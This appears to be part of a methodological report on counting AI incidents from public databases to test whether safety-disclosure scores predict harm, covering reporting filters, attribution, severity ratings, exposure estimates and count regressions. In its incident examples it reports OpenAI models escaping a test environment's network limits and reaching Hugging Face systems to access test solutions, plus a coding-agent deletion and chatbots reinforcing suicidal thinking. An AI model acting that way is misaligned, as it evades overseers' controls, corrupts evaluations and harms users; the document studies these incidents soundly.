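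Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading clusters of entries as evidence of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. About 15 of the 148 new entries in the batch from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. The harms were real enough to record, but they make up so much of the batch because one editor went looking for them. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland that happened in 2021, so a count by date of entry would put it five years late.

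### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe how incidents reach a database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and get it to somebody who will report it. Editors or software then have to pick up the report, and it has to fit the database's definition.

Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database passed all six. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models got past the test environment's network limits. They allegedly reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed the test solutions there. Mengesha and colleagues describe a contrasting hypothetical case, in which a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English gives lower scores to everyone from certain postcodes, and the lender eventually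 replaces the model without anyone naming the pattern.

**Detection.** Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it. Each borrower sees only their own refusal and cannot know that their neighbours were refused too. Slow, subtle and widely spread harms are missed at this stage.

Someone has to recognize an incident as an AI failure before a database can record it as one. To the victim, an intrusion by software agents can look like the work of human hackers. The entry for one such intrusion relies on OpenAI's own report that its models were involved. A borrower refused by an algorithm may blame a bank clerk or bad luck. People sometimes do recognize algorithmic bias, but often only because somebody could afford a lawsuit.

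Technology companies routinely log what happens on their servers, but a lender in an unregulated market may keep no records that show how its model treated different postcodes. Any records it does keep may be lost when it replaces the software.

**Reporting.** OpenAI told the public what its models had done. McGregor explains that companies often stay quiet because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain any written account of a harm and its causes. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar suits were waiting. Companies collect complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but these seldom reach the public. Governments can also withhold cases, such as those related to terrorism.

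The break-in drew wide coverage, and its entry links to 12 reports. A harm covered only by a local newspaper in a language few contributors read will probably go unnoticed unless an editor searches for such cases, as Atherton did in Kosovo. In 2024 the *Guardian* supplied more reports to the AI Incident Database than any other newspaper.

Li and colleagues note that both human-reviewed databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it must be "sudden". A break-in fits any of the definitions because it has a date and a victim. Harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking or the climate effects of computing, have no single event to record and rarely appear in the databases.

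The chances of passing each filter multiply. Suppose a dramatic failure of a well-known American chatbot has a 95 percent chance of passing each of the six filters, and a quiet failure elsewhere has a 70 percent chance. About 74 percent of the dramatic failures will end up in the database (0.95⁶), but only 12 percent of the quiet ones (0.7⁶). If one company has only dramatic failures and another has the same number of quiet ones, the first will appear to have caused about six times as many incidents.

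The gap between recorded incidents and the underlying harm can be very large. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. Only six concerned individual people; three were safety tests and three were composite stories. The researchers also estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 4 million American conversations. This estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Most of the conversations also presumably ended without injury. Even so, the estimate shows how little of this harm a news-based count can capture.

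Self-driving cars offer a firmer comparison because American companies must report crashes to the road safety regulator. The regulator recorded 1,021 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2025, most of which caused only property damage. The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI but has added fewer than 1,800 entries since it began.

### Which company an incident belongs to

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, which produced all or part of the AI system, and the deployer, which was responsible for it in use. In Incident 10, from 2014, Starbucks managers used scheduling software from a company called Kronos, which allegedly left workers with unstable hours and income. The editors list Starbucks as the deployer, so the incident is assigned to Starbucks if a researcher counts by deployer and to Kronos if the researcher counts by developer.

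| Counting rule | Kronos | Starbucks |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the developer | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the deployer | 0 | 1 |
| Charge every company involved | 1 | 1 |
| Split the incident equally | ½ | ½ |

In a test of coverage scores, it usually makes most sense to attribute an incident to the developer, since most of the scored documents are the developer's. But the developer would then be blamed even when its customer was at fault, for example if Starbucks managers had ignored Kronos's instructions or a customer had switched off an AI laboratory's safeguard. Attributing the incident to every company involved avoids having to choose one, but counts it more than once in any total.

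Coding agents and chatbots make the deployer field harder to use. Incident 1719 concerns a deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The AI Incident Database editors list "AI agent system users" as a deployer, so a count by deployer would assign the event to unnamed customers. For two similar deletions by an OpenAI model, the editors list the same group among those harmed.

Researchers must also decide whether to count incidents that are only alleged. In Incident 1783, on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before he died. The entry counts even if no court confirms this. Requiring a court finding would exclude most chatbot cases, and those that settle would never qualify. Where the facts were unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot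 persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong.

Software classifies allegations less predictably. On the same November day, the OECD monitor's software classified boasts about exam cheating as a hazard because nobody had confirmed them. It classified Arizona's criminal investigation into whether AI agents had infiltrated banks as an incident, on the grounds that the investigation itself indicated harm. If an investigation is enough to count as an incident, a company's count depends partly on how readily prosecutors open a case.

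Counts also depend on how editors divide harm into entries. Incident 1585 is a single entry, though it covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned over harmless images. Three American court cases in which judges sanctioned lawyers over filings with apparent AI errors each have a separate entry.

Counting victims would fix this problem but create a worse one. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each matching entry on chatbots and self-harm represented. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A count of victims could therefore make a company that publishes such a figure look thousands of times worse than a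 rival that has similar users but doesn't publish one. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini.

Misuse by outsiders raises a similar difficulty. In Incident 1534, Google alleged that a criminal group had used Gemini to build websites for text-message scams. Google made the tool, so a count by developer could attribute the incident to Google, even though the public knows about it because Google reported it. Such cases belong in the outcome if the checklist gives credit for detecting misuse, but they add noise if it covers only accidents and malfunctions.

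That noise is growing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that classifies the AI Incident Database's entries, found that the share of intentionally caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Some of these incidents are only loosely connected to the AI system. In June 2026, prosecutors in a murder case against a former American football player presented evidence that he had asked ChatGPT about an unresponsive person. The OECD monitor's software recorded the case as an AI incident with death as the harm.

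These decisions can greatly change a company's record. Among the first 122 entries in the batch that Atherton describes, 11 have titles that name OpenAI, ChatGPT or GPT-4o. Six of these appear from their titles to involve people who deliberately used the product to do wrong, such as by planning a stabbing or running covert political campaigns. Excluding them leaves five, and only one of those five titles, about a lawyer's citations, refers to an error that a court identified. OpenAI's count from the same three months of editing is therefore 11, 5 or 1, depending on which entries are counted.

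### How bad was it?

None of the counts so far separates minor incidents, such as a misread name at a graduation ceremony, from deaths. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge severity from the information in either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, so researchers usually add their own ratings. The most developed attempt is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to read the reports on each incident and rate the harm in ten categories. It records direct and indirect harm, and how much confidence the reports justify.

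In June 2025 the maintainer of the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale, partly to remove ambiguities in the definitions, and reclassified the whole dataset. Ratings from before and after the change are not comparable. On both scales, the distance between points has no defined meaning, and a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. A company with an average severity of 3 could therefore have had uniformly moderate incidents, or trivial incidents and a few deaths.

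The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well people agree on these ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents. They rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They also assigned each incident to a risk level under the European Union's AI Act.

The study used two measures of agreement. Exact agreement is the share of ratings on which both people chose the same category. It penalises a 2 against a 3 as heavily as a 1 against a 5 and, like the raw agreement on the transparency index, can be high by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. Each disagreement costs the square of the gap between the ratings, so a one-point gap costs 1 and a three-point gap costs 9. The total cost is then compared with the cost to expect if the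 same ratings were paired at random:

kappa = 1 − (actual cost / cost expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative number.

Exact agreement can be high while kappa is low, as an invented example shows. Suppose each reviewer gives a 3 to eight of the 100 harms and a 1 to the rest, but they give a 3 to the same harm only three times. They agree exactly on 90 of the 100 ratings. Each of the ten disagreements has a weight of 4, for a total of 40. Chance alone would produce about 14.7 disagreements, with a total weight of 59, so kappa is 1 − 40/59, or 0.32. Exact agreement is high because most types of harm are absent from most incidents, but the reviewers often disagree about which harms should get a 3.

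The two real reviewers' ratings had a kappa of 0.31 for severity, which is "fair" agreement by a common rule of thumb, and 0.56 for the AI Act risk level, which is "moderate". These figures are uncertain because they come from only two people rating ten incidents. The MIT team attributes the disagreements to differences in the reviewers' experience, gaps in the news reports and categories that rely heavily on judgement. More training might reduce some of these disagreements, but it can't supply facts that the reporters never obtained.

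Several language models matched or beat the human figure for severity, but that figure was low and the comparison favours the models. The researchers compared each model with the labels that the two reviewers settled on after discussion, whereas they compared each reviewer with the other's unrevised ratings. Discussion removes some individual mistakes, so a rater as good as either reviewer would usually agree better with the settled labels than with one reviewer's unrevised ratings.

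On the AI Act levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level only after the team revised the model's instructions using the same ten incidents. That result still needs checking on new incidents, which the team plans to do. On repeated runs, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer, right or wrong, 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

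Raters seem to agree more when they classify the type of harm. Two members of the team that studied harms to children independently coded a sample of 150 incidents. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the harm category and 0.67 for the kind of failure. Jiao and colleagues point out that the usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80. Agreement on whether to assume the worst about an unclear incident was lower, with an unweighted kappa of 0.58. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but a researcher who needs a severity measure could reasonably start with coarse facts, such as whether anyone died or needed hospital treatment, rather than a five-point scale.

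Noise in individual severity ratings partly averages out for a company with 60 incidents, but for a company with three, one disputed rating can change the average by a third of a point or more. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that go in the same direction each time. For example, if reports about famous companies contain more detail about victims, raters may score those companies' incidents as more severe even when the harm was the same.

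### What the company counts can support

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page covers 1,600 classified incidents, which the project also breaks down by alleged developer. Among incidents since 2015 that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14 percent and Meta for 10 percent, the two highest shares, according to the project's *AI Incident Tracker*. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene counted incidents by deployer instead and found Tesla first with 39, followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28, Amazon with 21 and OpenAI with 20. The two lists also differ in date, so the counting rule explains only part of the change.

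OpenAI's incident count rose steeply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The rise is at least as consistent with growing use as with declining safety. Any comparison between companies would have to adjust for differences in use and for incidents recorded years after they happened.

The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents, and whether it is known partly depends on the type of tool. A chatbot shows its maker's name, while a deepfake video usually carries no trace of the software that made it. Image, voice and video generators now account for around half of reported incidents. When the tool is unknown, the AI Incident Database's editors enter a placeholder, as they did for a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister promoting an investment scam. Incidents are therefore recorded under the names of companies that make chatbots, but often not under the names of companies that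 make voice cloners and image generators.

The databases are still useful. Mengesha and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on the true harm, once a researcher has removed duplicates and unsupported claims. They also argue that trends over time are more trustworthy than totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. That works for one type of harm and a fixed method of counting, but it would fail across a change like Atherton's search in Kosovo, or a year in which newspapers suddenly took an interest in chatbots and suicide.

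Richards and colleagues go further and accept that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from. They think the database is better evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to incidents. Since the editors began labeling official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had one. Researchers studying disclosure can treat these responses as a separate outcome and check whether companies that publish long safety documents also explain themselves after a failure.

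Researchers can also compare individual entries with companies' promises. In Incident 1535, OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded a user's suicide. A researcher can look up what the company's documents promised about such conversations at the time and check whether the allegation concerns a safeguard that was missing, one that failed, or one the company never claimed to have. This takes hours per incident and doesn't rank companies, but it doesn't depend on how many other incidents went unrecorded.

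## How to test the link statistically

Reading incidents one at a time can show whether a promised safeguard was missing, but not whether companies with higher coverage scores have fewer incidents. For that, researchers need counts, and the three factors behind every count of recorded incidents multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability.

A coverage score should tell us about the harm rate, which nobody observes directly.

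In an invented one-year example, Company A has a coverage score of 70 percent, 1,000 million user-months (a user-month is one person using the product for one month) and 50 recorded incidents. Company B has a score of 30 percent, 100 million user-months and 10 recorded incidents.

| What the researcher compares | Company A | Company B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 10 | 5 times |
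| Recorded incidents per million user-months | 0.05 | 0.10 | half |
| True incidents per million, if the recording probability is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B | 0.25 | 2.0 | an eighth |
| True incidents per million, if it is 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B | 1.0 | 0.5 | twice |

Suppose company A discloses more than company B, has ten times as much use, and has 50 recorded incidents to B's 10. A then has five times as many recorded incidents as B, but half as many per unit of use. Comparing their real incident rates also requires knowing how likely each company's incidents are to be recorded. If the probability is 20 percent for A and 5 percent for B, the records imply 250 real incidents for A and 200 for B, so A's rate per unit of use is one-eighth of B's. If the probabilities are swapped, the estimates are 1,000 for A and 50 for B, and A's rate is twice B's.

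Both pairs of probabilities fit the records perfectly. A is safer whenever its recording probability is more than half of B's, so a researcher who could show this wouldn't need to know either probability.

### Estimating exposure

Exposure is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, and self-driving cars are the easiest case, because companies count miles. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with benchmarks for human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises their work, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent lower and its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 percent lower. Kusano and colleagues also had to correct the human figures for underreporting, which amounts to estimating the probability that a crash is recorded.

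Even the number of miles driven has to be partly estimated. An industry association estimates the total for all American self-driving cars, but at irregular dates and only up to May 2025. To estimate the total for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues started from Waymo's published milestones, which imply about 170 million cumulative miles by December. Waymo accounted for 49 percent of the industry's miles by one source and 68 percent of the industry's crash reports by another, so they scaled up using the average of the two. That gave about 187 million miles for the industry in 2025, up from 57 million in 2024, and a fall in crashes from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash rate still falls if either share is used alone, but by very different amounts, to about 4.4 with 49 percent and about 7.5 with 68 percent.

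Mengesha and colleagues had no direct count of Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, so they estimated it. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They took the 18 percent who are American and used shares of web traffic to scale up for other chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end. They then applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and estimated about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

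There is no count of users for the open-source software behind many deepfakes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like. It added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halved each star's weight every two years, since old tools fall out of use. The total measures how available the tools are, but it is a poor measure of how often people use them. It also can't be tied to any company, so it can't help with a comparison of coverage scores.

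Units of exposure also differ in how much risk they carry. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of cars has to match geography, road type and operating conditions as well as miles. For chatbots, the mix of uses matters just as much. Suppose every company causes 0.02 incidents per million user-months of coding and 0.4 per million user-months of companionship. A company with 5 percent of its use in companionship will have 0.039 incidents per million user-months overall, and one with 25 percent will have 0.115. The second looks about three times as dangerous, though both are equally safe at each kind of use. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing companies within one kind of use, but companies rarely publish the breakdown this requires.

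Researchers can also test the link without exposure data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, given that a crash occurred. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they become a smaller share of the total, so the comparison doesn't require mileage data. For AI companies, a researcher could compare the incidents a documented measure should prevent with those it shouldn't affect. If company A has 5 recorded self-harm cases and 20 of invented legal citations, and company B has 4 and 8, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.5. Exposure cancels out if the same people are exposed to both harms, and the probability of recording an incident cancels out if it is the same for both. The second condition is doubtful because newspapers report one kind much more readily than the other.

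### Harm per use over time

Most published work on exposure follows one kind of harm over time and doesn't compare companies. Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question, such as "among these people or conversations, how many harmful events happened this year?" They estimate total harm and exposure in two periods and see which grew faster. They call the trend mitigating if exposure grows and harm per use falls, escalating if both rise, concentrating if exposure shrinks and harm per use rises, and receding if both fall. If the direction of either change is unclear from the data, they don't classify the trend.

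In the self-harm case, they estimate about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, two thirds more than the 2.4 million in 2024. Exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent, and they class the trend as mitigating. They also simulated the uncertainty, using rough guesses of how wrong each estimate could be. The trend was mitigating in 59 percent of the simulations, unclassifiable in 32 percent and escalating in 10 percent.

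The fall in the harmful share depends mainly on OpenAI's own tests of its models. An error in the 0.15 percent figure would not change the share, because the figure enters both the harm and the exposure and cancels out. From OpenAI's tests, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in 60 percent of such conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. They then assumed that every other chatbot improved in step. If the others, with perhaps 40 percent of the use, had stayed at 60 percent, the overall share in 2025 would have been about 44 percent and the improvement much smaller. This is a serious gap for anyone testing coverage scores, because the estimate assumes away the differences between companies that such a test relies on.

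Abraham and colleagues correct for reporting delays with a method from public health, where case counts also arrive late and incomplete. Incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to reach a database. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7 percent of incidents arrived within four months. The researchers divide each recent month's count by the share of incidents that usually arrive by that point. If only a fifth of last month's incidents would normally have arrived by now, 3 recorded incidents become 15. They never multiply a count by more than five.

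The correction for reporting delays matters when comparing companies whose failures surface at different speeds. A viral chatbot answer reaches the news in a day, while a biased hiring tool may come to light in a lawsuit two years later, so uncorrected counts for the latest year will understate incidents more for the hiring tool's maker than for the chatbot's. But the correction amplifies random variation, because one incident more or less in the latest month changes the corrected figure by five. It also cannot account for incidents that are never reported, because they have no reporting delay to measure.

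Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage, with a better source: the reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars after every collision. The monthly counts hardly correlated (r = 0.123), and shifting the series to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199 at most. A weak correlation is partly to be expected. The database covers the whole country and has only zero to four such incidents a month, so chance would blur the link even if editors caught a fixed share of collisions. These reasons are less able to excuse the result for Cruise, a robotaxi company. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the months after the suspension looked slightly riskier than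 the months before, because the suspension drew so much press. The difference was well within chance, but a method that detected safety should have shown a large fall.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare incidents with use. It seeks a measure like deaths per mile driven for the most advanced AI systems, and builds two indexes that both start at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two series from OpenAI and Anthropic on content reports, moderation and account bans. The usage index averages ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent.

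Trout and colleagues dropped each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left only the two companies' own figures in the incident index, with hardly any data for 2023. But dropping series tests only whether one or two of them drive the result, and all of them could mislead in the same direction. Trout and colleagues say the incident index is a weak measure because it mixes harm that happened, harm that companies prevented and harm that plaintiffs allege. They also have only three yearly data points, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

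Their most useful figure for comparing companies is a side calculation that uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1 times and its daily messages rose 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. The combined index fell by more than half per year on average. Part of the gap may come from better detection at OpenAI, which would raise the number of actions even if harm per message were falling. In the identity, better detection is a rise in the recording probability, and neither series has enough information to correct for it.

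### A regression for company counts

With scores, incidents and exposure for several companies over several years, the natural tool is a regression for counts. A suitable model is

log(expected incidentsᵢₜ) = log(exposureᵢₜ) + β × scoreᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + aᵢ + gₜ

where i is the company and t the year. Exposure enters as an offset, a term whose coefficient the researcher fixes at one, so that doubling the use doubles the expected incidents. The coefficient β is the object of the exercise. If β is −1 and the score runs from 0 to 1, a company that raises its score by 10 points can expect exp(−0.1), or about 90 percent, of the incidents it would otherwise have had.

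The model uses the previous year's score because companies rewrite their documents after incidents, so the current year's score would partly reflect that year's incidents. The company effect aᵢ controls for whatever stays the same about a company, such as its kind of product and its general fame. The year effect gₜ controls for changes that affect all companies, such as a rise in press interest.

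An invented example shows what these two terms do. Company C raises its score from 40 to 60 percent, and its recorded incidents fall from 0.08 to 0.06 per million user-months. Company D's score stays at 30 percent, and its rate rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The company effect accounts for D's higher rate at the start. Because D's documents did not change, its 20 percent rise is used to estimate the change that affected all companies that year. Without the new disclosures, C's rate would be expected to rise by the same proportion, from 0.08 to 0.096. Its actual rate of 0.06 is 37.5 percent lower than that, so a 20-point rise in the score goes with 37.5 percent fewer recorded incidents, or about 21 percent fewer for each 10 points.

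The company effect also absorbs some measurement error. If a company overcounts its users by a third every year, aᵢ absorbs the error, as it does a high but constant recording probability. However, only changes in the score then count as evidence. A company whose documents never change contributes nothing to β, and neither does one that had no incidents in any year. The existing indexes are poorly suited to this method. More than half of the transparency index's indicators changed for 2025, and the year effect removes only the average effect of the new list, so a company whose score fell most because of the new list will seem to have cut its disclosure. Laws that take effect in different places at different times could provide cleaner changes in disclosure.

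The offset also assumes that incidents grow in proportion to use. They may not, for instance if a product's earliest users are also the most reckless. A researcher can test this by estimating the coefficient on log(exposure) instead of fixing it at one, then checking whether the estimate is close to one. An estimate below one is ambiguous, though, because random error in the exposure figures also lowers the estimate.

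The remaining choice is how much the counts should vary around their expected value. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, sets the variance equal to the mean. A company that expects 10 incidents would then usually have between 4 and 16. Real counts swing more, because incidents cluster and companies differ in ways the model leaves out. In the deepfake data, Abraham and colleagues found 1.85 times the variation that a Poisson model allows. They moved to the negative binomial model, in which

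variance = mean + α × mean².

With α = 0.5 and an expected count of 10 incidents, the variance of a company's incident count is 60 instead of 10, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to almost 8.

This changes the comparison of A and B. Under the Poisson model, A's recorded rate is half of B's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.99, which just excludes equal rates. With α = 0.5, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 4, so the data give almost no indication of which company is better. α therefore needs to be estimated from the data. Abraham and colleagues found that 0.5 fitted the deepfake series best but chose 1.5, because lower values left too little variation for the next step of their analysis, a search for sudden shifts in risk. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but in a test of coverage scores, using 1.5 instead of 0.5 would widen every interval and could hide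 a real link.

Fitting a separate effect for each company can distort a negative binomial model's estimates when there are only a few years of data. A common alternative is to fit a Poisson model with company effects and enlarge the standard errors to allow for more variation than the Poisson model assumes. With a dozen companies, it makes sense to run both models and treat the results with caution if they disagree.

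### What the coefficient adds up

Suppose the regression works perfectly. The coefficient β still measures the effect of the score on recorded incidents, and the identity shows what that contains. Let the harm rate depend on the score through a coefficient βₕ and the recording probability through a coefficient βᵣ:

harm rate = exp(βₕ × score + other terms)

recording probability = exp(βᵣ × score + other terms).

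Multiplying these by exposure and taking logs gives

log(expected recorded incidents) = log(exposure) + (βₕ + βᵣ) × score + other terms.

The regression coefficient β is therefore the sum of the score's effect on harm (βₕ) and its effect on recording (βᵣ). Company and year effects can't separate the two, because harm and recording both change when the score changes.

Suppose a company improves its safety documents, the measures behind them cut its harm rate by 20 percent, and more openness about failures multiplies its recording probability by 1.5. Recorded incidents then change by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so they rise by 20 percent even though the company has become safer. They would rise by the same amount if the company's safety hadn't changed and its recording probability had risen by 20 percent. A 25 percent rise in recording probability would hide the improvement completely, since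 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Statisticians have modeled under-reporting in other fields. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes a model that Winkelmann and Zimmermann proposed in 1993 and that researchers have since applied to worker absenteeism, tuberculosis and traffic accidents. The model has one equation for the true rate and another for the probability of a report, each with its own predictors. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) treats the true counts as unobserved and estimates them together with the share reported.

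Such a model can separate harm from recording if some variable affects only one of them. For tuberculosis, the quality of local detection may influence how many cases officials find without influencing how many people fall ill. A coverage score plausibly affects both harm and recording, so it belongs in both equations. When the recording probability is small, as it probably is for most AI harms, the reporting equation is almost identical to the exponential form above, and the data again determine only the sum of the score's two coefficients. The researcher would need a variable that changes how many of a company's incidents are recorded but not how safe the company is, such as whether a newspaper has assigned a reporter to cover it. Otherwise the separate estimates will mostly reflect the model's assumptions.

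### Severity

A company might have as many incidents as its rivals but milder ones, so severity needs a separate test. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that the distribution of error severity varied across 21 openly available language models and wasn't determined by error rate alone. In 17 of them, serious errors were more common than they would be if error frequency fell exponentially with severity. These errors were on test questions and harmed nobody, but the results are a reason to doubt that a low incident count implies mild incidents.

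The simplest approach is to run the same regression on severe incidents only, for example those involving a death or a hospital stay. Severe incidents are likely to be recorded anyway, because deaths attract lawyers and reporters, so disclosure can't raise that chance much. Suppose companies A and B each have 100 real incidents, of which 10 are severe. Severe incidents have a 90 percent chance of being recorded at both companies. Mild incidents have a 30 percent chance at A, which is open about its failures, and 10 percent at B. The records will show 9 severe and 27 mild incidents for A, and 9 of each for B. Judged by total counts, A looks twice as bad, and judged by average severity, its incidents look milder. Only the severe counts correctly show that the two companies are equally safe.

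There are few severe incidents, so researchers would like to use the whole severity scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports that the June 2026 version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents. Each had 30 severity ratings from 0 to 5, one for each of ten kinds of harm along three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred). The paper uses only the order of the ratings, not the distances between them.

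An ordinal regression respects this. For every point k on the scale, it models the odds that an incident is rated k or higher:

log(odds of severity ≥ k) = θₖ + γ × score.

Each point has its own baseline θₖ, and the score shifts all the odds by the same factor. If a better score halves the odds, the chance of a rating of 4 or more might go from 20 to 11 percent, and the chance of 2 or more from 60 to 43 percent. The model fits badly if disclosure prevents minor harms but not grave ones, which researchers should check by fitting each cut-off separately. A more serious problem is that the data include only recorded incidents. In the example of A and B, A's incidents would appear milder, with 25 percent of them severe against 50 percent of B's, though the only difference is that more of A's small failures became public.

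The other common way to combine frequency and severity is to weight each incident by its severity, but this easily goes wrong. Abraham and colleagues gave self-driving incidents 1 point if negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe. Of 75 incidents, 72 fell into the two lowest categories and none was rated severe, even though the set covers years with known fatal crashes. The rating they used turned out to concern national security, and under it a navigation app's failure during a wildfire ranked above two deaths. The whole set came to 180 points. If the two deaths had received 50 points each, they would have made up more than a third of the new total, so one coding decision would have outweighed dozens of incidents.

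The number of news reports per incident requires no judgement, but it mostly measures press coverage. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that groups news about AI risks into incidents, has an average of 4.87 reports per incident, but a small number of incidents have far more.

All these methods fail for extreme events. Suppose every company has five ordinary incidents a year, each doing one unit of harm, and a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that does 1,000 units. Disasters then contribute 10 units of expected harm a year and ordinary incidents 5, so two thirds of the expected harm comes from events that almost never happen. A study of eight companies over three years has a 79 percent chance (0.99²⁴) of containing no disaster, in which case its results would reflect only the ordinary incidents. This is a particular problem when testing safety framework scores, because the measures they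 count are mostly aimed at disasters.

Self-driving cars show how much exposure a direct test would take. Suppose human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that its rate is below 3/N per mile. Showing that its rate is lower than that of human drivers would therefore take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo, the largest operator, had reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

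### How many companies it takes

A simpler test is to correlate companies' disclosure scores with their incident rates, but with so few companies, only a strong correlation would be statistically significant. With eight companies, the correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The threshold is r = t / √(t² + n − 2), where n is the number of companies and t is the critical value for n − 2 degrees of freedom, here 2.447.

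A true correlation of 0.5 with incidents would be impressive for a score based on companies' documents. The table shows how often studies of different sizes would detect it. The sizes 9, 12 and 16 are the numbers of companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, SaferAI's assessment and the White House scoring, respectively.

| Companies | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
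|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 23% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 80% |

A study needs about 29 companies to have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and none of these indexes has scored that many. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Small studies that do find a significant link will overstate it. If the true correlation is 0.5 and a study of eight companies counts only results above 0.71 as significant, every significant result will be at least 40 percent too high.

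Measurement noise increases the number of companies a study needs. Suppose the real correlation between safety practice and harm is 0.5, but differences in practice account for only 80 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in harm account for only half of the variation in recorded incident rates. The observed correlation will then be about 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.32, and the study will need 77 companies to detect it.

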